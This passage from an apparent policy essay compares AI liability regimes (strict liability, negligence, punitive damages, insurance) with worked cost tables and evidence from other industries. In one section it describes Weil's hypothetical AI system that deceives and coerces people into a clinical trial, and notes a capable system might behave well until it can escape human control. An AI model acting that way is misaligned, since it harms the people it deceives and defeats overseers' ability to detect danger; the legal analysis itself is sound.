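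Weil's view that courts will ignore the decision to release is also a prediction, and he bases it largely on car accidents. A company's decision to launch is much easier to examine than a driver's decision to make a trip, because the company has test reports and emails about it. The families suing over GPT-4o are already challenging the date of its launch. If a jury finds that OpenAI should have waited, Weil's prediction will look too pessimistic.

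Ramakrishnan has firmer support on causation, because the courts in *Zuchowicz* and *Gardner* relaxed the usual proof. But both claimants could point to a careless act. In *Zuchowicz*, for example, a government doctor prescribed an excessive dose of a drug. Weil is worried about victims who can't identify any careless act, and relaxing the proof of causation doesn't help them.

A developer that knowingly releases a model that is too dangerous could be liable under either strict liability or a fault-based rule. Only strict liability compensates the victims when nobody could have detected the danger, or when releasing the model was a reasonable risk that turned out badly. A developer can't guard against a danger it has no means of detecting, but strict liability would at least give it a reason to fund research into detection.

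### Benefits that developers don't collect

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while collecting only part of the benefits. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $100 million a year to its users and developer together, but the developer collects only $30 million. The chatbot also causes $50 million of harm a year by giving plausible but wrong diagnoses. Society is $50 million a year better off with the chatbot, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million a year and withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer could keep offering the chatbot if it had taken reasonable care, but the injured patients would bear the $50 million of harm themselves.

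The objection also applies to misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the model's developer would have to pay for the theft, though few people would blame a human teacher in the same position. Courts have been reluctant to impose liability in such cases even for negligence. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have driving licences.

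An English judge answered this objection in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), where sparks from a steam engine on a public road had set fire to a farmer's hay. He said that if the owner couldn't pay for the damage out of the engine's earnings, the engine was harming the public and should be suppressed.

Ramakrishnan responds that liability also affects what a product does. A developer could keep its chatbot on the market but train it to refuse medical questions. Even a generous government subsidy wouldn't solve this, because the developer could still reduce its liability by making the model refuse.

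This argument is convincing against strict liability for everything a model does, but the proposals are narrower. Under SB 358, the developer wouldn't owe anything for a reasonable misdiagnosis or a programming lesson, since neither would be a tort if a human did it. FLI's bill wouldn't cover the stolen cryptocurrency because the loss is too small.

FLI's bill is more open to criticism when deaths add up over a year. If a medical chatbot saved 5,000 lives but its reasonable mistakes caused 100 deaths, the developer would be strictly liable for those deaths and would get no credit for the lives saved. FLI could fix this by counting only deaths from a single incident, as SB 53 does.

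### Inferring carelessness from an obvious malfunction

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would keep the requirement of fault but let jurors infer it from a model's plainly wrong behaviour. The rule extends the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. The man won without showing what the warehouse staff had done wrong, because barrels don't usually fall on people unless somebody has been careless.

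Ramakrishnan expects that victims of an outrageous failure could usually find evidence of carelessness in the developer's files anyway. But the search is expensive, which lowers their settlements and may stop some from suing. In the milder version of the rule, jurors could infer carelessness from the malfunction but wouldn't have to. In the stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

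The victims of the phishing agent would also need courts to extend the duty of care to their financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to do this when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

| | FLI's bill | Rhode Island SB 358 | Ramakrishnan's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the victim must show, besides causation | The harm was catastrophic | The model's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and no user or intermediary intended it or could have foreseen it | The model clearly malfunctioned |
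| Can the developer win by proving it was careful? | No | No | Yes |
| An agent steals one family's savings by phishing | No claim under the bill | The developer pays | A jury decides whether the developer was careless |
| Who would have to act | A state legislature | The Rhode Island legislature | Courts |

The malfunction rule has a weakness if Weil is right about the technology. The inference in *Byrne* works because care normally keeps barrels from falling. If even the most careful developers' agents sometimes commit fraud, a fraud is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless. A developer with good records should then win, and the victims would get nothing.

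The rule is better suited to failures that other developers avoid. If most chatbots reliably refuse to encourage suicide and one doesn't, jurors have good reason to suspect its developer did something wrong. The case for strict liability is stronger for new kinds of failure that no developer has yet solved.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Even strict liability can't deter a disaster too large for the company to pay for. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a catastrophe that killed a million people would bankrupt almost any developer. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such disasters when their models cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse.

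In Weil's example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Compensation for their injuries might come to a few million dollars. But the case shows that the system will deceive and coerce people to reach its goals, which could be disastrous in a more capable system. Weil would have the court add punitive damages based on that larger risk.

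The method depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people, at $10 million per death, and the developer could pay at most $10 billion.

| Near misses expected per catastrophe | Damages needed in each case | What the developer could pay | Share of the risk it would bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |

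Weil accepts that punitive damages would do little in the second case, and says that lawmakers might then need to require regulators to approve models before release. He also recognises that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so the most dangerous models might produce the fewest warnings.

Existing law is another obstacle. A developer that took every known precaution would rarely meet the usual test for punitive damages. The Supreme Court has also limited their size, saying in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the trial participants received $5 million, a $10 billion punitive award would be 2,000 times as much.

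The Court has made exceptions. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a $10 million award for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it explained that the potential harm in such cases means harm to the person suing. The award Weil proposes would mostly reflect the danger to millions of other people. A legislature would have a better chance of charging for that danger through a separate penalty paid to the state, although courts can strike down excessive fines too.

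### Insurance and the ability to pay

FLI's bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance, but it makes it harder to avoid paying for harm by putting a dangerous project in a subsidiary with no money. Affiliated companies are liable too if they share day-to-day control over the development of models, though passive investors are exempt. A wealthy parent company could still avoid liability by leaving daily management to the subsidiary.

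Weil suggests that the law could require developers to carry insurance. Regulators would base the amount of cover on their estimate of the most harm a model was likely to cause, and insurers would evaluate the model before setting a premium. A developer's testing would then affect its premium, even if the testing did not affect its liability in court. Weil acknowledges that regulators and insurers would both need better methods for evaluating models than researchers have now.

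The insurance available in 2025 was small compared with the harms in FLI's bill. In October of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. At the hypothetical $5 million per death, $300 million would cover 60 deaths, which is below the bill's threshold of 100. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to settle claims.

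In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording to exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general business policies. Such exclusions also affect companies that use AI but don't develop it, such as a clinic with a chatbot.

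Insurers are particularly worried about many losses occurring at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses at the same time. Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, and they can't rely on that if thousands of businesses use the same faulty model.

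Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can't foresee all the ways it might cause harm, which makes the risk hard to price. The California Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) for refusing to hold the makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in other companies' parts. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknown hazards in every product that might be used with theirs.

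A law that required more insurance than anyone was willing to sell would effectively ban frontier models. Some supporters of strict liability might accept that because they think a company shouldn't create a risk that no insurer will take. But insurers may refuse to cover even a reasonably safe model if they have too little data. Legislators could let developers comply instead by putting their own money in a protected fund or sharing losses through an industry pool.

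Weil opposes one feature of the nuclear industry's system, a legal cap on liability. A cap makes the risk easier to insure, but a developer facing one has no financial reason to prevent damage above it. Removing the cap gives the developer a financial reason to prevent more damage, but only up to the amount it can pay.

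## One safety decision under each design: a worked comparison

A company's ability to pay also determines which safety measures are financially worth buying before anything goes wrong. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can buy a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. The table treats each price as the programme's full cost.

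| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm.

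### What the developer expects to pay

The developer compares different totals:

**Developer's cost = programme cost + (risk × chance of being held liable × the smaller of harm and assets) + fines and data payments**

The part in brackets follows a formula that the economist Shavell (1983) used in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* to compare lawsuits with safety rules. The calculations below assume that the developer is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $5 billion as a cost of $50 million. They also assume that the developer knows the risks, will release the model in any case and loses no customers after an accident. Unless stated otherwise, victims with a valid claim always win.

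The words "the smaller of harm and assets" matter most because this developer is judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. This developer can pay only 2.5% of the harm, so it ignores the other 97.5% when deciding how much to spend on safety.

The next table gives the developer's expected cost under strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute proposes for catastrophes, and under two versions of negligence. The cheapest choice in each column is in bold.

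| Programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | **$60 million** | $60 million | **$60 million** |
| Advanced | $75 million | **$50 million** | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

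Under strict liability, the developer buys the basic programme. The advanced programme would cost another $40 million and reduce the developer's expected payments by only $25 million, even though it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

Claimants can't collect money that the developer has already spent on safety. Deducting that spending lowers the $60 million to $59.9 million and doesn't change any of the rankings. The deduction can matter in other cases. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) found that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when care costs money.

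### Negligence and the standard courts set

Negligence can do better because enough care removes the developer's liability, while under strict liability care only makes a payment less likely. If courts require the advanced programme, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than buying the basic programme and risking everything it owns.

If courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer buys only the basic one. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives developers a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programmes, depending on how closely courts' decisions track the reductions in risk. The figures support this only for the advanced programme. A developer that bought the basic programme and lost every lawsuit would pay $60 million on average, so it would never spend $200 million to avoid being sued.

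A court that weighed costs against benefits correctly would require the comprehensive programme, but in this example it would get less safety than a lenient court. Ganuza and Gómez (2008), in *Realistic Standards*, show that this can happen whenever the defendant's assets are limited, and recommend a standard that takes those assets into account. Here, requiring the advanced programme would reduce the total cost to society from $2.01 billion to $1.05 billion.

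Their recommendation would be hard to put into practice. After a $200 billion catastrophe, jurors are unlikely to accept that the developer was right to save $150 million on safety. A standard that is lower for companies with fewer assets would also reward companies for keeping their assets elsewhere.

The developer also has to predict what courts will decide. Suppose it is sure they would consider the basic programme careless but unsure about the advanced one. It will buy the advanced programme only if it thinks there is less than a 40% chance that courts would consider that programme careless too. Ramakrishnan expects even a modest improvement in the chance of escaping liability to matter when the stakes are this high. But here the chance has to improve by more than 60 percentage points, because the developer itself has only $5 billion at stake.

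His argument is stronger when a precaution makes a catastrophe smaller but no less likely. In another of his examples, a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Suppose the developer has $5 billion and the riskier release would earn it $30 million more. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $50 million either way, so it chooses the riskier release. Under negligence, if courts would accept the safer release as careful, choosing it saves the developer $50 million in expected liability, more than the $30 million it gives up.

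### Harm that would have happened anyway

The negligence figures assume that a careless developer pays for any catastrophe its model causes. Normally the law makes it pay only for harm that its carelessness caused. *Insolvency and Biased Standards* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2009) illustrates the difference with a cricket ground whose owner should have built a ten-foot fence but built a nine-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball crosses between nine and ten feet above the ground and hurts someone, but not if it crosses higher, because that ball would have cleared the proper fence too.

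Suppose courts require the advanced programme and the developer buys the basic one. Half of the possible catastrophes would have happened even with the advanced programme. If a court could tell which half and did not hold the developer liable for them, the expected cost of buying the basic programme would fall from $60 million to $35 million, less than the $50 million cost of the advanced one. Stremitzer and Tabbach show that negligence then leads to the same care as strict liability.

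In practice a court probably couldn't tell. The outcome would depend on how it dealt with the uncertainty:

- **It requires proof that carelessness was more likely than not the cause.** The probability is exactly 50%, so the victims lose. Stopping at the basic programme costs the developer only $10 million.
- **It awards full damages because carelessness raised the risk.** This follows the reasoning in *Zuchowicz*. Stopping at the basic programme costs $60 million again, so the developer buys the advanced one.
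- **It awards half the damages, to match the 50% probability.** Stremitzer and Tabbach favour this approach. Half of $200 billion would still bankrupt the developer, so it again buys the advanced programme.

Negligence therefore has an advantage over strict liability here only if courts relax the usual requirement to prove causation. Ramakrishnan expects them to, but his argument about bankruptcy depends on that prediction being correct.

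### How much the developer must have to lose

A richer developer has more reason to buy safety. Under strict liability, moving from the advanced to the comprehensive programme costs $150 million and lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points. This is worth it only if the developer has more than $37.5 billion in assets, because 0.4% of $37.5 billion is $150 million.

Under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme, a developer that buys it removes the 0.5% risk of having to pay that it would still face with the advanced one. Dividing $150 million by 0.5% gives a threshold of $30 billion. Stremitzer and Tabbach provide a general method for finding such thresholds, which they suggest legislators could use to set minimum capital or insurance requirements.

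| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $5 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $35 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| $50 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

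Negligence leads to more safety than strict liability in only two ranges: between $4 billion and $8 billion if courts require the advanced programme, and between $30 billion and $37.5 billion if they require the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer falls in the first range. Above $37.5 billion, strict liability leads to more safety than negligence does under lenient courts.

The owners' incentive to pay for safety depends on everything they would lose in a bankruptcy, including future profits. If investors value a company at $50 billion because they expect it to grow, its owners could lose that $50 billion even if the company has only $5 billion in the bank. They would then have reason to buy the comprehensive programme under strict liability.

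Legislators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can exclude companies that should be allowed to operate. A $37.5 billion minimum would exclude the $5 billion developer even if it bought the comprehensive programme and its expected harm were therefore $200 million, which it could easily pay.

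Compulsory insurance would let the developer continue. If it had to insure the full $200 billion under strict liability, a fair premium would be $2 billion with the basic programme and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the developer would choose the comprehensive programme. But if the insurer couldn't tell which programme, if any, the developer had bought, it would have to charge the same premium regardless, and the developer would buy no programme.

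A risk-neutral developer wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily. With the basic programme, it would pay $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Smaller cover would be enough to change its safety decision, since $32.5 billion on top of its own $5 billion reaches the strict liability threshold. That cover is still more than 100 times the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025.

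Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic risks, ideally from a specialised insurer that developers own jointly. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because such an insurer would add little to what the developer already has to lose.

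### Payments that don't depend on the harm

Suppose the developer owes $1.5 billion for pirated books, as Anthropic did in *Bartz*. It owes the same amount whatever it spends on safety, so if this is its only liability, it buys no safety programme.

The payment can also weaken other liability rules, because it leaves the developer with only $3.5 billion to lose. If courts applying a negligence rule require the advanced programme, the basic programme now costs the developer $45 million, including expected damages, while the advanced one still costs $50 million. The developer therefore switches to the basic programme, which doubles the risk of a catastrophe.

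California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The fine alone therefore justifies spending at most $1 million to avoid a violation, and even the basic programme costs $10 million. SB 53 leaves injury suits in place, so a more realistic comparison adds the fine to negligence liability. If courts and the state both require the comprehensive programme, the fine raises the cost of stopping at the basic one from $60 million to $61 million. The fine would have to exceed $140 million to change the developer's decision, or $280 million if the state caught only half of violations. Penalties that apply only after the catastrophe, like most of those in SB 1047, would add no deterrence because the developer would already be bankrupt.

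Under Illinois's SB 3444, the developer could publish its safety documents and owe nothing for a catastrophe unless it had been reckless. If a court wouldn't consider it reckless to buy no safety programme, the developer has no financial reason to buy one. If a court would consider that reckless, buying nothing costs $100 million and the basic programme costs $10 million, so the developer buys the basic one. The recklessness test works like a negligence rule with a very low standard of care.

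A certificate like the one Dean Ball proposed could do better, but developers would have to want it. Suppose courts require the comprehensive programme, so an uncertified developer's cheapest option costs $60 million. The developer would accept a certificate that required the advanced programme, because that costs $50 million and protects it from lawsuits, but would refuse one that required the comprehensive programme. Strict certifiers would therefore attract only developers with more to lose from going uncertified.

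The EU directive changes the developer's chance of being held liable. If a victim has less than a 20% chance of proving a defect, the $5 billion developer buys neither programme. A presumption of defect that raises the chance above 20% makes the basic programme worthwhile, but the developer wouldn't buy the advanced one even if liability were certain. The AI LEAD Act could work like either negligence or strict liability, depending on whether the claimant has to prove carelessness.

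### A harm the developer can pay for

Most of these problems disappear if the worst possible harm is $2 billion. The total cost to society is then $40 million with no programme, $30 million with the basic one, $60 million with the advanced one and $202 million with the comprehensive one. The basic programme is the best choice, since the two larger programmes cost more than the extra harm they prevent.

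Under strict liability, the developer makes the same choice because it can pay the full $2 billion, so its costs match society's. Under negligence, it would buy the basic programme even if a court mistakenly required the advanced one, because paying for the harm would cost less than meeting the standard.

The remaining problem is that many victims never collect. Suppose the $2 billion is the total of thousands of thefts by an AI agent, and only a quarter of the losses lead to payment. Without a programme, the developer expects to pay $10 million in damages. With the basic programme, it spends $10 million and still expects to pay $5 million in damages. It therefore buys nothing, even though the programme would save society a net $10 million. The developer gains from buying the programme only if more than half of the losses lead to payment.

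Punitive damages can correct this. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award them only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If only a quarter of the losses lead to payment, courts could make the developer pay four times the loss in each of those cases. Its total payment would again be $2 billion, and the developer would buy the basic programme. The punitive part would be three times the compensation, well below the ratio of ten that worried the Supreme Court in *State Farm*.

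Larger awards wouldn't help with the $200 billion harm. Even if victims claimed only a quarter of it, they would be owed $50 billion, ten times what the developer has.

### The results together

The table assumes that the developer has $5 billion. The negligence rows also assume that a careless developer pays for all the harm.

| Design | Choice if the harm is $200 billion | Choice if the harm is $2 billion | What drives the result |
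|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Comprehensive | Basic | The cost of each programme and the harm it prevents |
| Data payment alone | None | None | The payment is the same whatever the risk |
| $1 million fine alone | None | None | The fine is less than the cheapest programme |
| Publication safe harbour | None, or basic if buying none is reckless | None, or basic if buying none is reckless | What courts consider reckless |
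| Negligence, if courts require the advanced programme | Advanced | Basic | The standard, the developer's assets and the proof of causation |
| Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive programme | Basic | Basic | The standard costs more than the developer expects to lose |
| Strict liability | Basic | Basic | The developer's assets |
| Strict liability, if a quarter of the harm is claimed | Basic | None | The share of victims who collect |

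The results for the first three legal designs depend heavily on the assumption that accidents don't hurt the developer's business. If a catastrophe would cost the developer more than $1 billion in future profits, the developer would buy the basic programme even without the threat of a lawsuit.

Business customers can also give a developer a reason to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The company isn't liable for accidents and its reputation doesn't suffer, but it still gains from safety because customers will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses. It may invest too little because it collects only part of the benefit. In the $2 billion example, the basic programme prevents $20 million of expected harm. If customers would otherwise bear that harm, the developer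 will buy the programme only if the fees they pay rise by more than half of what they save. Tsoy's model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, so it is weak evidence that customers would lead a developer to guard against catastrophes.

According to Trout, competition for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government rescue also reduce safety spending. If the owners expected a rescue to save half of their $5 billion, they would have only $2.5 billion to lose and would choose the basic programme even if courts required the advanced one.

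A regulator could avoid the problem of limited assets by requiring the comprehensive programme before the model's release. The developer would comply if it expected to earn enough from the model. But a regulator often knows less than the company about the risks, as Shavell explained in 1983. If half of all models could cause $200 billion of harm, half could cause $2 billion, and the regulator couldn't tell them apart, it should require the comprehensive programme for all of them. For each of the less dangerous models, this would cost society $172 million more than the basic programme.

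Shavell's usual solution is to combine a lower regulatory standard with liability, so that companies with more dangerous products choose to exceed the standard. This wouldn't work for developers with $5 billion to lose, because strict liability gives them no reason to go beyond the basic programme. If each developer had $50 billion to lose, strict liability alone would lead those with more dangerous models to buy the comprehensive programme and the others to buy the basic one.

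## Evidence from other industries on liability and safety spending

In the worked comparison, a developer adds up its expected costs and picks the cheapest programme. Real companies may not behave that way, and no published study measures whether liability changes what AI developers spend on safety. The closest evidence comes from older industries, where economists have compared companies or states with more and less liability. Most measured research spending or patents, which are easier to observe than safety spending.

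### Liability and research

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) tested critics' long-standing claim that American product liability makes companies afraid to develop anything new. It compared large manufacturers' liability insurance costs with their research spending in the mid-1980s. At the average level of liability cost, liability raised research intensity (research spending relative to a company's size) by 15%, but the effect was negative at very high levels. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were trying to avoid design-defect claims.

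The study has two weaknesses as evidence about safety. Industries with riskier products may simply need more research, and the figures don't separate work on a safer engine from work on a faster one.

Small aircraft may show the effects of very high liability. Viscusi reports that insurance came to about $100,000 per plane and that Cessna stopped making small planes. Victims or their families sued the manufacturer after 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. In the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, Viscusi argues that liability often blocks new products that would have reduced accidents.

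Liability can also influence manufacturers through their customers. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied US states that, between 1985 and 2005, capped what patients could win from doctors for pain and suffering. Patents on medical instruments in those states fell by about 14%, mostly after five years. The fall was largest in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue most often. They argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, and that the caps weakened this demand.

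A clinic that might owe damages for a chatbot's dosing error likewise has a reason to pay more for a model that makes fewer such errors. The AI LEAD Act would weaken this incentive, since it would usually allow the clinic to be dismissed from the case when the developer can pay.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, the same two economists, Galasso and Luo (2019), found a large negative effect on innovation when patients sued suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Other suppliers of polymers and silicone became alarmed, and many stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

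Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the rest, even excluding jaw and breast implants, where the lawsuits had started. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. In 1998, Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they took part in designing or making the implant, and patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

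They name AI as a field where this could happen again. Like DuPont, a company that sells access to a general-purpose model may ban medical uses if medical apps bring in 1% of its revenue and most of its lawsuits. But DuPont sold a raw material, while a model developer trains the model that answers the medical question and can do far more to prevent a bad answer. A company that rents out computing power is more like the polymer supplier and has a better claim to an exemption.

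### Whether the products became safer

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits over a device, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new device of that type. Competitors making that type of device also cut back, by about half as much. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and applications for the defendants' other product lines did not decline.

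The devices that companies did introduce during the lawsuits seem to have been safer. They led to fewer reports of deaths and injuries, and these reports made up a smaller share of all reported problems. Devices introduced after the lawsuits did even better. Defendants also filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits, but the increase ended when the lawsuits did. The main limitation is that Galasso and Luo didn't know how many patients used each device, so there may have been fewer injuries partly because fewer patients used them.

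Some of the delay occurs because a redesign can look like an admission that the old design was defective. States differ on whether jurors may hear about a redesign, but lawyers still advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit. Chatbot companies, by contrast, have often added safeguards within weeks of being sued.

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell doubt that lawsuits over widely sold products are worth their cost. They argue that liability adds little because buyers already avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators already set safety standards. They found only a few statistical studies, on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and none showed that liability had reduced accidents. They estimate that legal and administrative expenses consume about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. Goldberg and Zipursky replied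 in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that so few studies can't support such a broad conclusion, and that the law exists partly to let injured people hold a company to account, whether or not that reduces accidents.

The 2024 device study supplies some of the evidence that Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find. Their argument also applies poorly to frontier AI, because buyers can't tell how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and most of the victims wouldn't be buyers. The regulation they rely on is also weak, since SB 53 lets each developer write its own standard. Their argument is stronger for consumer chatbots, where a scandal can quickly drive users to a competitor.

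Liability can make accidents more likely if it leads users to take less care. In 1994 Congress ended most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, found that an aircraft became less likely to crash once it passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. People might likewise check a chatbot's medical advice more carefully if they couldn't sue its developer, but a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals has no similar chance to take care.

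### Compulsory planning in factories

In the 1990s, 14 US states began requiring factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and write a plan for reducing pollution. The laws didn't dictate the methods or the size of the reduction, which makes them a good parallel to SB 53. *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) used data on just over 31,000 plants across the country and found that plants covered by the laws reduced their toxic releases by more than other plants did. The covered plants were also more likely to change their production to create less waste.

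These figures come from the companies' own reports. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) describes companion research on Massachusetts, where a plant had to report a chemical only above a certain quantity. A plant that dropped just below the threshold disappeared from the data but kept polluting. This could account for up to 40% of the state's reported decline.

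Later research found smaller reductions. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* covers nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and puts the reduction from pollution prevention programmes at 11% to 15%. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* estimates a 24% reduction in states that adopted such programmes early and 5% in states that adopted them late. These estimates don't show how long a plan keeps working at a particular plant, because an average over many years can hide a large gain at the start and none afterwards.

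In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) want regulators to take the same approach to AI, because its uses are too varied and change too fast for fixed rules. Besides the pollution studies, they cite a fall in foodborne illness after regulators required food companies to plan for hazards. They add that the approach never guarantees good results.

Stavins and Miller's project also produced a model of when compulsory planning is likely to cost less than ordinary regulation. In the model, planning does best when companies differ greatly from each other, the risk is hard to measure, ordinary rules would require the regulator to know a great deal, and the size of the risk is uncertain. Frontier AI meets the last three conditions but perhaps not the first, because the few frontier developers build their systems in broadly similar ways.

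But when a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether the plan is working. A factory can estimate its toxic releases every year, but a developer whose plan is meant to prevent a catastrophe will normally have none to report, whether the plan is good or useless. The lesson from Massachusetts applies here too. California requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to injury or worse, so a low number of reports would be weak evidence that few thefts had occurred.

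### Whether fear of lawsuits discourages testing

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) is the classic account of why a company might prefer not to know whether its products are harmful. Someone with cancer who sues a chemical manufacturer has to show that the chemical can cause that cancer. If nobody has tested the chemical, the claim fails for lack of evidence. Testing costs money, and a finding of harm would give claimants the evidence they need. Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had skipped basic tests.

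Whether a company saves money by not testing its product for faults depends on what it would cost to fix them. Suppose a product has a hidden fault that would lead to $100 million in claims. Victims would win 20% of the time without test results and 80% with them.

| | Fix costs $10 million | Fix costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company doesn't test | Expects to pay $20 million | Expects to pay $20 million |
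| Company tests and fixes the fault | Pays $10 million | Pays $50 million |
| Company tests and sells anyway | Expects to pay $80 million | Expects to pay $80 million |

The company gains by testing if the fix is cheap and the test costs less than $10 million, but it does better not to test if the fix is expensive. This is worrying for AI because developers don't yet know how to fix some dangerous behaviour at any price.

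Chemical companies left many of their chemicals untested. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency found no public data from basic toxicity tests for 43% of the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities, and a full set for only 7%. This is consistent with Wagner's theory, but federal law rarely required tests on chemicals already in use, so companies may have skipped them to save money rather than to avoid lawsuits.

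Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be worse for AI. Regulators often push makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test despite the legal risk, but AI developers face much less of this pressure. They also employ most of the people who could discover the risks, so any risks they don't look for may go undiscovered.

The same logic gives developers a reason to publish a model's weights, since downloaded copies are harder to trace. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability partly offsets this incentive, because a developer that publishes its weights without a good reason risks being found careless. Strict liability doesn't offset it in this way, because it applies whether or not the developer was careless.

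AI developers have a harder time than chemical makers keeping the public ignorant of their products' faults. Testing a chemical for cancer can take years, but outside researchers can put thousands of questions to a released chatbot in a day and expose any faults that show up in its answers. Developers can still keep the public ignorant of faults in models they use only internally, and of rare behaviour that takes special access to detect.

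The best evidence on disclosure comes from an exception in how the FDA handled reports of problems with medical devices. The agency normally publishes these reports, but from 1999 to 2019 it let some manufacturers file summary reports in a separate database, which received 5.8 million reports and was kept from the public. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely after public reports but not after hidden ones.

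Publishing bad news can therefore hurt companies. But Galasso and Luo didn't find that manufacturers had used the database to hide their worst problems. Manufacturers with more deaths and injuries filed fewer hidden reports, partly because FDA rules restricted such filings. People in the industry said the attraction was being able to file in bulk. California's incident reports for frontier AI are also exempt from public records requests. The device industry's experience suggests that this exemption would make developers more willing to report incidents, but would also lead to fewer lawsuits because some potential plaintiffs would never learn of them.

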